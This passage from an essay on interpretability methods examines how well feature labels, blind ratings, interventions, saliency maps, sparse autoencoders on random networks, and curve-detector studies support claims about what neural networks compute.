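Mentions that the feature misses barely affect even this fairer version. If the collection held 8,000 bridge tokens instead of 800, recall would drop from 50 to 5 per cent, but accuracy would stay at about 70 per cent because bridge tokens would still make up less than 1 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is inactive. To measure recall, researchers have to start from text that fits the label, as the 2025 study of feature sensitivity did by generating passages.

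Bills and colleagues tested labels on a mix of a neuron's strongest examples and random ones. Bricken and colleagues noticed that, for a rarely active feature, this mainly tests whether the label distinguishes large activations from zero, so they drew half of their test passages from across the feature's range of activity. For each feature, Claude had to predict activity on 540 tokens it had not seen, and its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

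They also tested the labels on evidence that wasn't used to write them. A label describes the text that activates a feature, but a good label should also help predict which words the feature makes the model more likely to produce. Claude used the labels to tell those words from random ones, and was right on average 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50. I find this more convincing than another test on activations, although Claude still got about one word in four wrong for features.

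### Blind human ratings

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any of these scores. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which intervals came from features. He gave points for how confident he was in an explanation, how well it fitted both the activations and the words the unit promoted, and how specific it was. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so for a typical neuron he could not form a hypothesis.

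Hiding the type of unit stopped Jermyn from simply favouring the new method. But he was an author of the paper and may have seen enough units of both types to guess which he was rating. He was also the only rater, and annotators can differ a great deal, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. Such differences probably don't explain a gap between 12 and 0, but a stricter rater might have given the same features an 8 instead of a 12.

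### Changing the unit

A label can predict a feature's activity perfectly even if the network doesn't use the feature. An autoencoder learns only from activations, so it could pick up patterns in the text that don't affect the model's output. To rule this out, researchers change the feature and check whether the output changes.

When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and report that text generated this way matches the feature's interpretation. Nobody had trained the autoencoder to produce these effects, so they are good evidence that the model uses the feature.

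Interventions support narrower conclusions than researchers often draw from them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare several common methods with the claims made for them. A good label score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active. If disabling a circuit changes the model's behaviour, the circuit affects behaviour on the prompts tested, but it may not be the only mechanism and may not matter on other prompts.

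*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a tiny network. Its two parts, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Disabling A doesn't change the output because B still copies X, so a researcher might conclude that A is irrelevant. But a network reduced to A alone also gives the right output every time, so another researcher might conclude that A is the whole mechanism.

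Settling this requires setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which a person who thought only B mattered would not have predicted. The right intervention is obvious in this example, but finding it is a research problem in itself in a large network, where one route may take over from another only on certain inputs.

### Saliency maps from random networks

A null comparison runs the same analysis on a system that lacks the claimed mechanism. If the analysis gives equally good results there, the original results are not evidence for the mechanism, however careful the measurements were.

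In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end, and made new saliency maps at each step. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the two methods that resemble edge detectors, hardly changed even after the network had lost everything it had learned. Ordinary GradCAM maps did change.

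For gradient times input, the result depended on how they measured similarity. When they ranked pixels by absolute value, the maps from before and after randomisation stayed similar, as they also did to the eye. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A paper that reported only the signed correlation could have said that the method passed, even though the outline visible in the maps depended little on the network.

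Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled labels. These networks had only memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as a reader would expect it to for a network that recognised the digit.

Later work disputes how much a failure on these tests means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. It used images containing two objects and trained models to identify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then passed the test, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps differed from a random network's. In a photograph of one bird, a map has little to highlight except the bird, so maps from trained and random networks can look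 alike. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the original test on images and found that randomizing the weights changed the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified.

Guided Backpropagation maps can evidently contain some information about a trained network. But a viewer can't tell from the map of an ordinary photograph whether that information is there, and most of the illustrations in question are of ordinary photographs.

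### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with several random versions, including the model before any training. They trained autoencoders on all of these models, picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder, and scored the features' labels by fuzzing.

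Labels for features from trained and random models got similar scores, and in the largest model the two sets of results overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, so the model had no information linking two occurrences of the same word. Scores in this control fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features.

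An ordinary random network does better than the control because it responds consistently to a given word. Suppose a feature of a random network is active only on the word "file". The label "the word 'file'" is then correct and deserves a high score, but that score is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

To look for a difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

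H = − Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from earlier to later layers, as expected if later features respond to ideas rather than particular words. The random models generally had lower entropy, and it didn't rise across layers. But the control had high entropy throughout because its features didn't respond consistently to any word, so high entropy by itself doesn't show that a feature is meaningful.

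In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer model with a version whose weights they had shuffled. In the shuffled model they found many features for single words and others they could not interpret, and they published all of them. Their automated scores were lower for the shuffled model than for the trained one. This is consistent with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models.

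Heap and colleagues' results show that a high average label score is not enough to conclude, as is common, that a sparse autoencoder's features are computations the model learned. They tested one family of language models, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

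### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the dead salmon experiment with a BERT network given random weights. It fed the network 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for components of its activity that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. Several passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, as would be expected by chance across so many components. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

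The paper calls the correlations the easy case, because an ordinary correction for multiple tests would remove them. The probe is harder to dismiss. It really can predict sentiment from a random network, so the question is how much better it does on a trained one. The paper's proposed test compares the trained network with B random copies:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

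With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper used 100 copies in each of three experiments.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network compared with a simple baseline | Trained network compared with 100 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film-review sentence is positive (BERT) | Much better in every layer | Not significantly better in any layer |
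| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better than always choosing the commonest | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia) | Much better | Clearly better by the final layers |

BERT may still learn something about sentiment, despite the result in the first row. A sentence containing "terrible" is probably negative, and even a random network gives "terrible" its own recognisable pattern, which the probe can use. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might find a real difference.

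The random copies in the last row kept the trained network's word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. A striking world map drawn from a middle layer could therefore get most of its accuracy from the input vectors.

### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure that critics often lump together:

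- **Estimation error.** The result would change with another dataset, setting or random starting point, or it depends on a missing correction for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If the bridge feature responds to several unrelated things, no short label will describe it well.
- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with A and B.
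- **A mismatch between measure and claim.** The researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by treating a probe's ability to read sentiment as proof that the network computes it.

According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest of these problems because more data of the same kind does not resolve it. I suspect mismatch is more common in illustrated articles. In the bridge figure, for example, the 20 passages are accurate evidence about the feature's strongest activations, but the caption is about all of its activations.

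The paper asks researchers to state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured error, and whether their claim is about description, prediction or cause. They should then report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how their explanation compares with suitable null models. Much of this takes little computation, as some null models need only one extra run of the network. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. This exemption would cover many illustrated articles, provided they present their findings as hypotheses.

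### Stating assumptions and setting thresholds

Two position papers from 2026 propose related requirements. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions that would reveal it, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make a causal claim to list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For a sparse autoencoder, one such assumption is that its features are the units the model actually uses, rather than one of many possible ways to divide up the activations. Lin and Liu cite a study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

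Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. By their count, five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three partly did so. They chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the figures are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu also make at least one factual mistake, describing Bricken and colleagues' model as GPT-2.

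Their larger audit, of 30 papers, again found no section on assumptions. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They couldn't tell from these whether a paper had such a section, so the result is very weak evidence that the papers lacked one.

Lin and Liu's request is still reasonable, and authors could go further by committing to a standard before they see the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* briefly recommends this practice, known as pre-registration, which psychologists adopted after many of their findings failed to replicate. The bridge article's author might have written down in advance that the label would count as correct only if it fitted at least 80 per cent of a random sample of activations, and if few features from a random network did as well. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Its main value is to stop the author from scoring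 the label on both kinds of sample and then reporting only the better result, 100 per cent instead of 70.

### Metrics that miss the point

Olah and Jermyn worry that measurement can mislead as much as pictures. They describe papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it carefully. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science" because the care goes into measuring the metric, when it was needed in checking whether the metric tracks the property.

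Their example comes from their own laboratory. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports an attempt to improve sparse autoencoders. The usual training method keeps most features inactive by charging a penalty in proportion to each feature's activation x. Unfortunately, this also makes strong activations weaker than they should be. The researchers replaced it with

penalty = (A / B) tanh(Bx)

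where A and B are constants. When x is close to zero, this pushes the activation down with force A, like the usual penalty. As x grows, the push fades, and by Bx = 3 it is about 1 per cent of A. Strong activations should therefore keep their size.

The new autoencoders did better, often by a wide margin, on the combination of two standard metrics: how few features were active at once and how much of the model's performance was preserved. But when the researchers inspected the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many more features were active very often, the most frequent on over 10 per cent of the data, and the researchers could not correct this despite considerable effort.

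This is a good argument for looking at the features, but a weaker one against measurement. Neither metric measured interpretability, so both could improve while interpretability got worse. A blind rating or a test of the labels might well have exposed the problem. Anthropic later returned to a tanh penalty in a redesigned autoencoder, so the early inspection did not settle whether the idea was any good. By August 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included a post on ways to evaluate the interpretability of features.

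The results from random networks better support Olah and Jermyn's objection. Label scores are at least meant to measure interpretability, and many people took high scores as a sign that an autoencoder had found something the model learned. Only a comparison with random networks showed how unreliable that sign was. That comparison was itself a measurement, so testing metrics addresses Olah and Jermyn's concern better than avoiding metrics does.

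### Whether numbers persuade too

If readers can mistake polish for evidence, they might also mistake numerical precision for evidence. Research on this is limited and mixed. A chemical formula made a drug claim more persuasive in Tal and Wansink's study, but accuracy statistics alone did not make people agree more often with the biased bar-exam model in Correll and colleagues' study.

Readers may think error bars cover every kind of error. Suppose a researcher tests the bridge label on the top 20 passages and it fits all of them. The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent, although the true rate for the whole feature is 40 per cent. The interval is correct, but it covers only uncertainty about passages as extreme as those 20. Testing more of these passages would make the figure more misleading, because the interval would narrow.

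A number is easier to check than a picture. If a label fitted 20 out of 20 examples, a reader can ask which 20 they were, and a critic can repeat the count with a different sample. It is much harder to say what result would contradict a beautiful grid of images.

### Curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues' *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021) are as polished as anything in Distill, but their claims depend far less on how they look. They study the family of GoogLeNet units that *Zoom In* had introduced, and *Curve Detectors* sets three standards for describing them. The units should respond to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies curves (causality), respond to many kinds of curves (generality), and have no unrelated second function (purity). Bricken and colleagues later adopted similar standards for features. The bridge feature would score poorly on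 purity, with a precision of 40 per cent, and on generality, with a recall of 50 per cent.

Cammarata and colleagues examined photographs from across the units' range of activation, which is the main check on purity. They also weighted activations by strength, a method that Bricken and colleagues borrowed for the Arabic feature. To test causality and generality, they drew artificial curves and varied the angle and the radius. The drawn curves have no background, so the response can't be explained by other things that usually accompany curves in photographs.

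Another test rotates a photograph that activates one of the detectors. As the curve turns away from that detector's preferred angle, its response fades and the detector for the next angle responds more strongly. We would expect this across the whole family if each unit detects curves at a particular angle, and it would be an odd coincidence if the units were responding to something else.

*Curve Circuits* explains how the network builds curve detectors from simpler units, mostly line detectors. To test this explanation, the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand and obtained units that behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce curve detectors, though the original circuit may have details that the copy lacks.

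These tests are convincing together because they have different weaknesses. Suppose that a wrong description would pass each of three tests 30 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, it would pass all three only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). A feature visualization and a row of the photographs that most activate the unit are far from independent, because both show only the upper end of the unit's range. Tests using drawn curves, rotated photographs and hand-set weights are much closer to being independent. Even without the feature visualizations, the two articles give good reason to believe that these units detect curves.
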